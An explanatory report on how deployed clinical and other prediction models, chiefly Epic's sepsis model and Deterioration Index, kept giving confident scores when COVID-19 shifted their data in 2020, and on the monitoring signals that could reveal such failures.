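# Confident errors by deployed prediction models when COVID-19 changed their data in 2020

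## Why a model can stay confident when its data change

A prediction model is a computer program that takes data about a person, a transaction or a place and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how much electricity a city will use tomorrow. Developers build the model from past records with known outcomes, and an organisation then runs it on new cases every day. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old records. In the spring of 2020, within weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic taking hold, new cases in hospitals, banks, shops and power grids no longer resembled the records their models were built from.

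Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. Medical papers usually call this "dataset shift". Some shifts are harmless, but others make a model wrong about a large share of its cases. The model's scores may not reveal these errors, because a score can be close to 0 or 1 and still be badly wrong.

### From inputs to a score to an action

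Most of the models at issue are classifiers, which sort cases into two groups. A classifier is a mathematical function that takes a list of inputs (such as temperature, heart rate, and white-cell count) and returns a number, or score. To turn the score into a decision, one picks a threshold and flags every case that scores above it, as *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes. The function stays fixed until someone retrains it, so the same inputs give the same score whenever they are recorded.

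When a model's score serves as a probability, its confidence is greater the further the score is from 0.50, so 0.97 and 0.03 are equally confident and 0.50 expresses no confidence either way. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies. Among all patients who score 0.90, for example, about 90 in 100 should turn out to have the condition. Perfect calibration means P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s for every value s, where S is the score and Y is the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the same definition for any number of classes, and notes that the usual calibration methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A calibrated model is therefore calibrated for a particular population, and can lose calibration when that population changes, even if its code stays the same.

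Many organisations use confidence-based routing, in which a model's confidence determines which cases a person sees. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a common version with two thresholds. The system automatically rejects cases below the lower threshold, accepts cases above the upper one, and sends the rest to a human reviewer. If the scores are calibrated and the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, a limited review budget is best used on the cases nearest 0.5. Muric and Minton also assume that the reviewer is perfect, so every false alarm in their scheme comes from a case the system decided automatically.

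Three measures of performance recur in the evidence from 2020. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model flags. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a model can rank patients well and still assign the wrong probability to all of them.

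### What changed in spring 2020

Fewer patients came to US hospitals, and the mix of patients changed. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Emergency Department Visits* (Hartnett, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2020) compared four weeks from late March 2020 with the same weeks of 2019. Emergency visits dropped 42%, from about 2.1 million a week to 1.2 million. The share of visits by children aged ten or under fell from 12% to 6%. The share for exposure to infectious disease, or screening for it, rose to 3.8 times its 2019 level, while the share for influenza fell to 16% of its 2019 level.

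Household income and spending moved in directions that rarely go together. US consumer spending fell 6.9% in March and another 13.6% in April, while personal income rose 10.5% in April because of government payments, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays* (2020). Wages and salaries fell about 8% that month. What people wanted to buy changed even faster. In several countries, COVID-19 products took less than a week to fill Amazon's ten most common searches, according to a Benton Institute summary of *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

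*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) gives rising unemployment combined with mortgage forbearance (permission to pause repayments) as the likely reason UK banks had to recalibrate models. Stay-at-home orders kept commuters off the roads and out of their offices, which changed traffic as well as when and where people used electricity.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

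If X is the inputs and Y is the outcome, the joint probability P(X, Y) describes the full pattern of the data. It factors as either P(X) × P(Y | X) or P(Y) × P(X | Y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes while the other stays the same.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each outcome for given inputs does not change. The halving of young children's share of emergency visits is an example, provided a child with given signs was still as likely as before to have a given illness. A model that worked equally well for adults and children would perform as well as before, but one that was weaker on adults would perform worse on average, only because its case mix (the make-up of the patients it is used on) had changed.

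**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. The outcome becomes rarer or more common, but patients who have it look the same as before. Influenza in April 2020 is an approximate example. Under label shift, each patient's odds change by the same factor as the overall odds. If flu's overall odds fall to roughly 0.16 of their old level, a patient whom the model scores at 0.60 (odds of 1.5) has odds of about 0.24, a probability of 0.19. This calculation also assumes that patients without flu look the same as before, but in April 2020 many of them were coughing because of COVID-19.

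**Concept drift** is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the same inputs now lead to a different outcome. The standard pandemic example is the changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives this change as the reason the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

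Some writers use the term concept drift only when P(X) stays the same, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) do in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The pandemic seldom caused this "pure concept drift", because a new disease brings in new patients and changes what their symptoms mean at the same time. Dolin and colleagues also warn that a test for covariate shift assumes that P(Y | X) is unchanged, which nobody can usually verify from the inputs.

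### Why the score need not fall

In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients in a month. A pattern of signs, such as fever with a fast heart rate and fast breathing, appears in 100 of them, and 90 of those 100 have sepsis. The hospital's model has learned this rate and scores the pattern 0.90. The hospital acts automatically on any score above 0.85 and sends middling scores to a doctor for review. The pattern therefore produces 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

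Then a new virus arrives that causes the same signs. The hospital again sees 1,000 patients, but 300 now show the pattern, and still only 90 of them have sepsis. The true rate of sepsis among patients with the pattern is now 30%, but the model still scores them at 0.90 because it applies the same function to the same inputs. False alarms rise from 10 to 210, and none of them goes to review.

Bayes' rule shows where the change came in. Suppose that 10 further patients have sepsis without the pattern, in both months, so that there are 100 septic patients each time. Then:

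P(sepsis | pattern) = P(pattern | sepsis) × P(sepsis) / P(pattern)

The probability that a patient with these signs has sepsis is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 0.90 before the change and 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.30 after it. Sepsis is as common as before and looks the same, but the denominator has tripled because more patients with something else show the same signs. The model still uses 0.90 because it learned that ratio from the earlier month and has no input that records the month.

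How bad this looks depends on the performance measure. The true positive rate is 90% in both months. If the model gives every patient without the pattern the same low score, AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.83, which many hospitals would still accept. Positive predictive value falls from 90% to 30%.

Checking the model against its own confidence does not help here. If the model is calibrated, the expected number of false alarms is the sum of (1 − score) over the flagged cases, as in Muric and Minton's formulas. That sum is 10 before the change, which is correct, and 30 after it, when the real number is 210. Commercial monitoring tools use a more refined version of this calculation to estimate accuracy before outcomes are known. Solozobov (2026) notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that concept drift destroys the calibration these estimates depend on, after which they are typically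 too high.

When new cases look unlike anything in the training data, a model's confidence often falls, with its scores drifting towards the middle. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a drop in confidence as an alarm for TabPFN, a model pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables. On eight datasets where a natural shift had damaged accuracy, the alarm went off 89% to 100% of the time. It also went off every time on a bank-marketing dataset where accuracy had fallen by only about four percentage points, less than their cut-off for harm. A fall in confidence is therefore a useful but imperfect warning. The problem in the invented hospital is that its new patients match a pattern the model has seen many times, so its confidence does not fall.

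### The signals that could reveal it, and when they arrive

A monitoring signal is a measured quantity that could show a model has stopped working as intended. Six kinds are relevant to the 2020 cases.

| Signal | What someone measures | Soonest arrival | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | How often each input value or pattern occurs | Same day | Pattern rises from 10% to 30% of patients |
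| Alert rate | Share of cases the model flags | Same day | Triples, from 10% to 30% |
| Confidence | Typical scores; share of cases sent to review | Same day | Pattern still scores 0.90; no extra reviews |
| Staff complaints | Reports from people who see the alerts | Within days, if staff have a way to report | 210 false alarms to complain about |
| Measured accuracy | Predictions against true outcomes | After the label delay | Positive predictive value falls from 90% to 30% |
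| Business outcomes | Losses, waste, shortages, extra work | Often weeks or months | Needless tests and antibiotics |

The same-day signals are especially useful because they can be checked without outcome data. Drift detectors automate this check with a statistical test that compares recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. In the invented hospital, anyone watching the alert rate would have noticed a change at once.

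A tripled alert rate in an epidemic may mean that the model is failing or that many more patients have sepsis. Suppose that 300 patients show the pattern and 270 of them have sepsis because of a bacterial outbreak in the town. The model's inputs, alert rate and confidence would be the same as in the month when a virus caused the pattern, but this time its confidence would be justified. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what is wrong with the patients.

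In a worse case, 100 patients show the pattern, as before, but only 30 of them have sepsis. This is pure concept drift, and none of the same-day signals changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) shows why mathematically. Any statistic computed from the inputs alone is a function of X, so if P(X) stays the same, the statistic's distribution does too, whatever happens to P(Y | X). The model's score is also a function of X, so its distribution stays the same as well.

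Experiments show that monitors that don't use outcome labels can miss a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues scrambled that link on ten datasets without changing the inputs, and accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the ten, their detector's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. On the tenth, their sampling had slightly altered the inputs, and the detector picked that up. When they instead changed how common each outcome was, the detector clearly caught the change on seven of the ten. Solozobov added artificial drift to about 590,000 online transactions, and the monitor caught every case in which the inputs changed but missed concept drift in which they did not. These tests were deliberately extreme. The pandemic changed inputs almost everywhere, so label-free monitors had more change to detect in 2020 than in the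 hardest of these tests.

Measuring a model's accuracy would show whether its confidence is still justified, but this can't be done until the true outcomes are known. The time between a prediction and knowledge of its true outcome, called label delay, varies widely. It is a day for a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand. In the national system that Hartnett and colleagues used, 74% of emergency visits are received within 24 hours, but it typically takes a week to receive 75% of the discharge diagnoses. Solozobov reports that labels for card fraud take days or weeks because customers have to notice the charge and report it. Some clinical outcomes take months or years.

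Labels may also never arrive. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) calls a label censored when a fixed observation window closes before the outcome is known. A payment still undisputed after a week is probably genuine, but some such payments are frauds that the cardholder has not noticed yet, so accuracy figures for the most recent week are always provisional.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gives rough estimates of how much delayed labels slow the detection of a model's decline. Its monitor raised an alarm when positive predictive value fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant labels, the alarm came soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it came several simulation steps later, and with a one-month delay, it never came. The last result was nearly guaranteed because a month took up 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, but the timescale is close to that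 of spring 2020. The United States declared a national emergency on March 13, and emergency visits reached their lowest point in the week of April 12–18. That week, a monitor with a one-month delay would have been using outcomes from the middle of March.

Confidence-based routing delays labels for the confident cases, where they matter most. A reviewer's verdict is usually the fastest label an organisation can get, often on the same day, but reviewers see only the uncertain cases. In the invented hospital, they would keep producing prompt, reassuring figures for middling scores while the 210 false alarms accumulated among the confident cases. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the confident cases as well would help and add little work.

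Staff complaints are the only signal that can come early and still carry information about outcomes. A nurse who examines a flagged patient and finds a viral infection has effectively supplied a label before the discharge diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues rely on such observations, advising clinicians to report when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment and hospitals to make reporting easy. Dolin and colleagues are less hopeful. They describe checks by clinicians as manual and sporadic, and think that serious harm may already have occurred by the time anyone notices a decline. They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after deployment. Both groups argue more from experience than from measurement, and whether complaints give early warning probably depends on the kind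 of error. False alarms interrupt staff, who then complain, but a septic patient whom the model scores at 0.03 triggers no alarm that would prompt a complaint.

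## Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses reported getting more than they could handle. This is the clearest record of staff complaints stopping a model that year. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use for patient records. Researchers later counted the model's alerts at 24 hospitals before and after COVID-19 arrived. The alert rate almost certainly rose, but the count doesn't show whether the alerts had become less accurate, and the people closest to the case have given different answers.

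### The model and its record before the pandemic

Epic released the first version in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item of a patient's data by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

The x's are vital signs, laboratory results, demographics, existing illnesses, medications and procedures. The b's are weights that Epic estimated from the records of three health systems. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021).

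Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee in charge of such models, explains the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its threshold for inpatients at 6, and many other hospitals use 5 or 6, Singh notes in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Read literally, a score of 6 means a 94% chance that the patient won't develop sepsis in that time, so an alert at that threshold is not a confident prediction of sepsis. The model's most confident predictions are scores near 0, which trigger no alert, so its confident errors are septic patients whose scores stay that low.

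The sepsis model made many errors before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 paper by Wong, Singh and others at Michigan, covers 38,455 hospital stays there between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or two thirds. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Its AUROC was 0.63. It was also poorly calibrated, so reading its score as a probability of sepsis was unsafe even in 2019.

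Most correct alerts gave doctors little new information. Only 183 of the septic patients the model flagged had not received timely antibiotics. That is about four a week, compared with about 150 hospital stays a week that had an alert. Switching the alerts off in 2020 probably removed little benefit, if these rates still held.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when it built the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely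 used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when another Michigan team used only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

This suggests a second way COVID-19 could have raised scores. If doctors gave feverish patients antibiotics as a precaution, those orders alone could have raised the scores, whatever illness the patients had.

Epic objected that the validation skipped the tuning a hospital does before it uses the model, and cited work in Colorado where the model beat the hospital's existing warning score. The complaint about tuning is only partly fair, because Michigan's nurses used a threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

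### The pause and the count

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. It did so because nurses said the number of alerts felt "untenable", which Singh calls a qualitative report. No published account mentions an automatic monitor, chart or accuracy measurement that prompted the decision, so staff complaints are the only monitoring signal known to have worked at the time.

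In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (November 2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues checked whether the nurses' impression matched the alert volume. They used scores from November 3, 2019 to April 25, 2020 from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The hospitals had computed these scores at the time, so the signal was in their records during the first wave, a year and a half before the analysis was published. The researchers applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals' timelines so that day 0 fell in the week of the first COVID-19 case.

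The study's main comparison is between the week that began 21 days before the first COVID-19 case and the week that began 21 days after it. The average number of patients in hospital fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients flagged on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and reached 23% in the following weeks. (The 18% in the earlier validation is higher than 9% because it counts anyone flagged at any point in a stay.) The share generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Michigan's pause coincided with the rise.

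Cancelled operations can't account for the whole rise in the share of patients with alerts. Even if the model would never have flagged any of the patients missing from the wards, the earlier 953 alerts a day would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14.4%. The actual share was 20.5%, because there were also 410 more alerts a day. Those extra alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, or sick with something else.

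### When an alert-rate chart would have fired

A hospital could have plotted the share of patients flagged each day and investigated whenever it rose above a limit. A common limit is three standard errors above the normal share, or p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal share and n is the number of patients. The eight weeks before day 0 give p = 9.03%. The table applies this rule to the weekly figures from the 24 hospitals. The patient and alert numbers are daily averages.

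| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share flagged | Limit, all hospitals pooled | Limit, one hospital with 900 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −56 to −1 (average) | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% | n/a | n/a |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
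| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% | 10.1% | 11.9% |

In the pooled data, the share crosses its limit in the week starting on day 7. A single hospital needs a higher limit because its daily figures are noisier. If its share followed the average, a hospital with 900 patients would have crossed that higher limit in the week starting on day 14. Michigan paused its alerts around days 21 to 28, so a daily chart there might have given between a day and two weeks of notice before the pause. Nurses may have complained before the chart crossed its limit, but the published accounts don't date their first complaints.

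This calculation was made in hindsight and probably overstates how well the chart would have worked. The formula treats patients as independent, but many of the same patients are on the wards from one day to the next. The weekly share already varied between 8.5% and 9.6% before the pandemic. A three-standard-deviation limit based on that variation would be about 10.3%, only just below the 10.6% in the week from day 7.

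Aligning the hospitals by their first case also makes the rise look sharper than it would on a chart by calendar date, because the virus reached them at different times. Nobody was pooling data from these 24 hospitals in March 2020, and at some of the smaller ones the chart might not have signaled a change at all. The baseline covers only one autumn and winter, which is too little to show how the share normally moves in spring.

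A bigger weakness is that the first crossing would have given anyone investigating it little reason to change the model. In the week from day 7, the model raised 911 alerts a day, slightly fewer than before the pandemic. The share rose only because there were fewer patients, and managers knew this because they had cancelled the operations themselves. A chart of the number of alerts would have raised an alarm in the week from day 14 at the earliest. That number also better reflects what nurses experience, since each alert takes up someone's time however many other patients there are.

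### Were the alerts wrong?

The case for model failure is based on *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that Finlayson, Singh and others published in July 2021. It attributes the "spurious" alerting both to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, which would be covariate shift, and to a changed relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift, without clearly distinguishing the two. The letter has no data on either, as it uses Michigan only as an example in a short argument about oversight.

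Four months later, Singh was also an author of the 24-hospital count, which is worded more cautiously. Wong, Cao and colleagues write that dataset shift *could* have caused the extra alerts. They add that cancelled surgery and sicker patients can explain the higher share of patients flagged, and they list as a limitation that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy. They also note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that is short of resources.

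The argument for concept drift is still fairly strong if sepsis means bacterial sepsis. Alerts rose 43% after the first wave arrived, so correct alerts would also have had to rise 43% for the same share to be right, even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. That would have required a surge in bacterial infections as well as viral ones. The model was also known to give false alerts for patients with breathing trouble. Anand Habib, a physician in San Francisco, described a patient with a worsening lung disease whose breathlessness and rapid heart rate set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day, MedCity News reported. COVID-19 brought many patients with the same signs into hospitals.

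Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* notes that viruses can also cause sepsis. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. If a patient's organs were failing because of the virus, a sepsis alert was arguably correct, but it was not much use because hospitals had designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis.

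In a later evaluation of the model's second version, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked the same scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Of 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays, 5,832 involved sepsis under the definition most common in research, 3,881 under the one for public-health surveillance, and 2,366 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. Even in an ordinary year, the choice of definition can more than halve the number of cases that count as sepsis, which also reduces the number of alerts that can be correct.

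Even if patients were sicker, the model may still have become less accurate. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022, in which the first version did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within hospitals for version 2, whose AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients are harder to rank when nearly all of them have abnormal vital signs. A hospital that sends its elective patients home and fills up with severe cases should therefore expect a lower AUROC, even if the same signs still mean the same thing.

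Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right, can rise even when a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk. Among the most urgent emergency arrivals, 18% had sepsis by the research definition, compared with 0.1% of those whom staff triaged as less urgent. An alert is more likely to be right in the first group, even though the model ranks those patients less well. So the alerts of April 2020 could have been right more often than before while the model's ranking got worse.

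The published evidence firmly establishes that Michigan had too many alerts, while a fall in their accuracy is plausible but assumed. A doctor's review of the records of a few hundred patients flagged in March and April 2020 would do much to settle whether accuracy fell, but neither the letter nor the count includes one. The model's confidence doesn't help to decide, because the count gives only the share of patients who scored 6 or higher. That share rose, and it would have risen whether or not the patients had sepsis.

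### The second version, and how hospitals check it

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its developers replaced billing codes with a clinical definition of sepsis, and a hospital can retrain the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, as of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

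Epic's original sepsis model has not performed better in later testing. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside evaluations of several Epic tools, including the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models, which is a reasonable objection for hospitals that have since upgraded.

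Version 2 performed better than version 1 when Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems, including Michigan. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1. Version 2 had its lowest AUROC and positive predictive value at Michigan. The researchers also note that studies of research models such as COMPOSER have generally reported better results than version 2 achieved.

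The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The same score therefore means different things at different hospitals, and one hospital can't use another's threshold. Retraining the model can also change what a score means, so a hospital that monitors its alert rate would need a new baseline each time.

Alerts are still common despite the better ranking. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Using each patient's highest score, as is usual, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated the model hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse sees, checking whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within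 the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated this, AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Muting may reduce nurses' complaints and would lower alert counts, but it would not make the model more accurate.

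In the Boston data, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours after arrival reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% afterwards. An unusually busy day for admissions would therefore raise the overall alert rate even if each kind of patient scored as before. Plotting the alert rate separately by time since arrival would remove much of this effect.

Accuracy is hard to measure directly when staff act on the alerts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians who respond to a prediction may prevent the outcome, which changes the labels the hospital uses to judge the model. An alert that leads to early treatment and saves a patient from sepsis could be recorded as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues worry that alerts could also make the model look more accurate than it is, because their definition of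 sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. They found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after version 2 was introduced, so this effect was probably small there.

Running a model silently, with nobody seeing its scores, avoids both problems. Mass General Brigham, one of the four systems in the 2020 count, did this with version 2 from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues calculated its AUROC for each week and detected no drift. This is only mildly reassuring because nothing like the spring of 2020 happened in those months. Michigan's pause could have served as a silent run in spring 2020 if the hospital kept recording the scores, but the 24-hospital count used them only to tally alerts.

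## The Epic Deterioration Index in COVID-19 patients

While Michigan's nurses were complaining about sepsis alerts, dozens of US hospitals began using another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, to predict which COVID-19 patients would soon get worse. Epic had built it from records that ended in 2016, and nobody outside the company had published a test of it on any patients. Researchers later found that the index ranked COVID-19 patients by risk about as well as it ranked others. But at the threshold where its warnings were mostly right, it missed most of the patients who deteriorated.

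### What the index predicts

The index estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon need a higher level of care. It is an ordinal logistic regression, which is related to the sepsis model's formula but predicts ordered levels of severity instead of a yes or no. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the two levels as escalation within 12 hours (a transfer to intensive care or a call to the hospital's emergency teams) and death within 38 hours. Epic therefore lets each hospital set a medium-risk and a high-risk threshold.

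The index uses a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations, such as whether the patient needs oxygen. Every 15 minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 using only the latest value of each input, so one unusual heart-rate reading can change the score a lot. Singh, who also helped evaluate this index at Michigan, described scores going from 70 to 30 to 40, which made trends hard to act on.

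### How hospitals used it in spring 2020

Hospitals drew different conclusions from the same score, according to Awesome Capital's *Hospitals use AI to predict Covid-19 patient decline, before knowing it works* (2020), a repost of a STAT news article. Parkview Health, with nine hospitals in Indiana and Ohio, looked at nearly 100 cases. Of the patients who scored between 38 and 55, 75% eventually went to intensive care, so doctors used that range to help decide whom to watch closely or move to a larger hospital. Michigan looked at 200 patients and found the index most useful at the ends of the scale. These findings may be compatible, because a patient on the way to a score of 80 may well pass through Parkview's range first.

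Michigan urgently wanted a low-risk threshold because in March 2020 it expected three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It was preparing a field hospital in an indoor running track. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that Michigan chose the index two weeks before the field hospital's planned opening, to help decide which patients could safely go there. Stanford tested the index but saw too few COVID-19 patients to judge it, and Duke avoided predictive models because conditions were changing from month to month.

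Epic publicly expressed confidence in the index. Its *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020), dated April 22, quotes a doctor who credited the index with helping to save lives. In another STAT article, reposted by Awesome Capital (2020), a spokesperson said the company's own check had shown that the index performed well and needed no changes. Seth Hain, a senior vice president at Epic, said the company had asked whether COVID-19 appeared similar to other respiratory illnesses in the model, and whether the model could detect patients' rapid decline.

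Hain's first question concerns only the inputs. COVID-19 patients could resemble pneumonia patients in every recorded value and still deteriorate more often, which is concept drift. Answering the second question requires outcome data, and Epic released little. A second statement from Epic (2020), dated May 18, cites a study at six health systems but doesn't give its AUROC. It reports that at Parkview, in over 40% of cases in which a patient needed a ventilator, the index showed high risk more than three hours ahead, so more than half of these cases may have had no such warning.

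Critics objected mainly that Epic had not published the model's weights or details of its training patients, so outsiders could not check whether it treated groups of patients differently. Writers at Brown University (2021) noted that medicine had a history of adjusting scores for race, and warned that the index might contain hidden biases.

### The Michigan evaluation

Singh, Valley and colleagues published the first independent test in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They studied 392 hospital stays by adults with COVID-19 admitted at Michigan between March 9 and May 20, 2020. They excluded another 215 stays that began in intensive care, because those patients had already deteriorated. The outcome was intensive-care treatment, mechanical ventilation or death in hospital, whichever came first. It occurred in 103 of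 the 392 stays (26%), half of them within 2.5 days of admission.

Using each patient's highest score before any such event, the researchers found an AUROC of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.84). They then chose two thresholds with help from intensive-care doctors.

About 14% of patients reached the high threshold of 68.8, and 74% of those deteriorated. However, only 39% of all the patients who deteriorated had reached the threshold. The median warning time was 24 hours, but a quarter of the warnings came less than 90 minutes before the patient deteriorated.

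The low threshold, 37.9, was for the 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated. Of these, 55 later deteriorated. The index ranked patients in this group much less well, with an AUROC of 0.65. Among those who had stayed below 37.9 throughout the first 48 hours, 90% did not deteriorate later. The paper gives the size of this low-risk group as 14 patients, or 13%, which doesn't fit a total of 286. Its other percentages imply about 50 patients, of whom five deteriorated.

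The scores did not differ by race or sex, and AUROC was similar across demographic groups. The confidence intervals were wide because there were so few patients, so the researchers could not rule out bias against Black patients, who made up 43% of the stays. Patients with chronic lung disease had higher scores but not a clearly higher rate of deterioration. Of the 53 patients with metastatic cancer, 22 (42%) deteriorated, yet their scores were no higher than other patients'.

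It is unclear whether doctors saw the scores. Singh and colleagues write that clinicians could not see them, but the STAT article and Reuter both describe Michigan staff using them. If a high score ever prompted a move to intensive care, the score would have counted as a correct prediction.

### Why good ranking gave few early warnings

The index could have an AUROC of 0.79 and a true positive rate of 39% because AUROC counts every correctly ranked pair of patients, however low their scores. If a patient who deteriorated peaked at 60 and one who did not peaked at 50, the index ranked them correctly, but neither reached the threshold of 68.8. Much of the index's good ranking came from such differences below the threshold, which do not affect the true positive rate.

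The percentages translate into roughly these numbers:

| If the hospital gave extra review only to... | Patients left without it | Of these, later deteriorated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who reached 68.8 at any time | 338 of 392 | 63 (19%) |
| Patients who reached 37.9 in the first 48 hours | About 50 of 286 | 5 (10%) |

Under the first rule, 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated would have had no extra review. The high threshold is therefore reasonable for choosing a few patients to receive more attention, but it is a poor basis for withdrawing attention from the rest.

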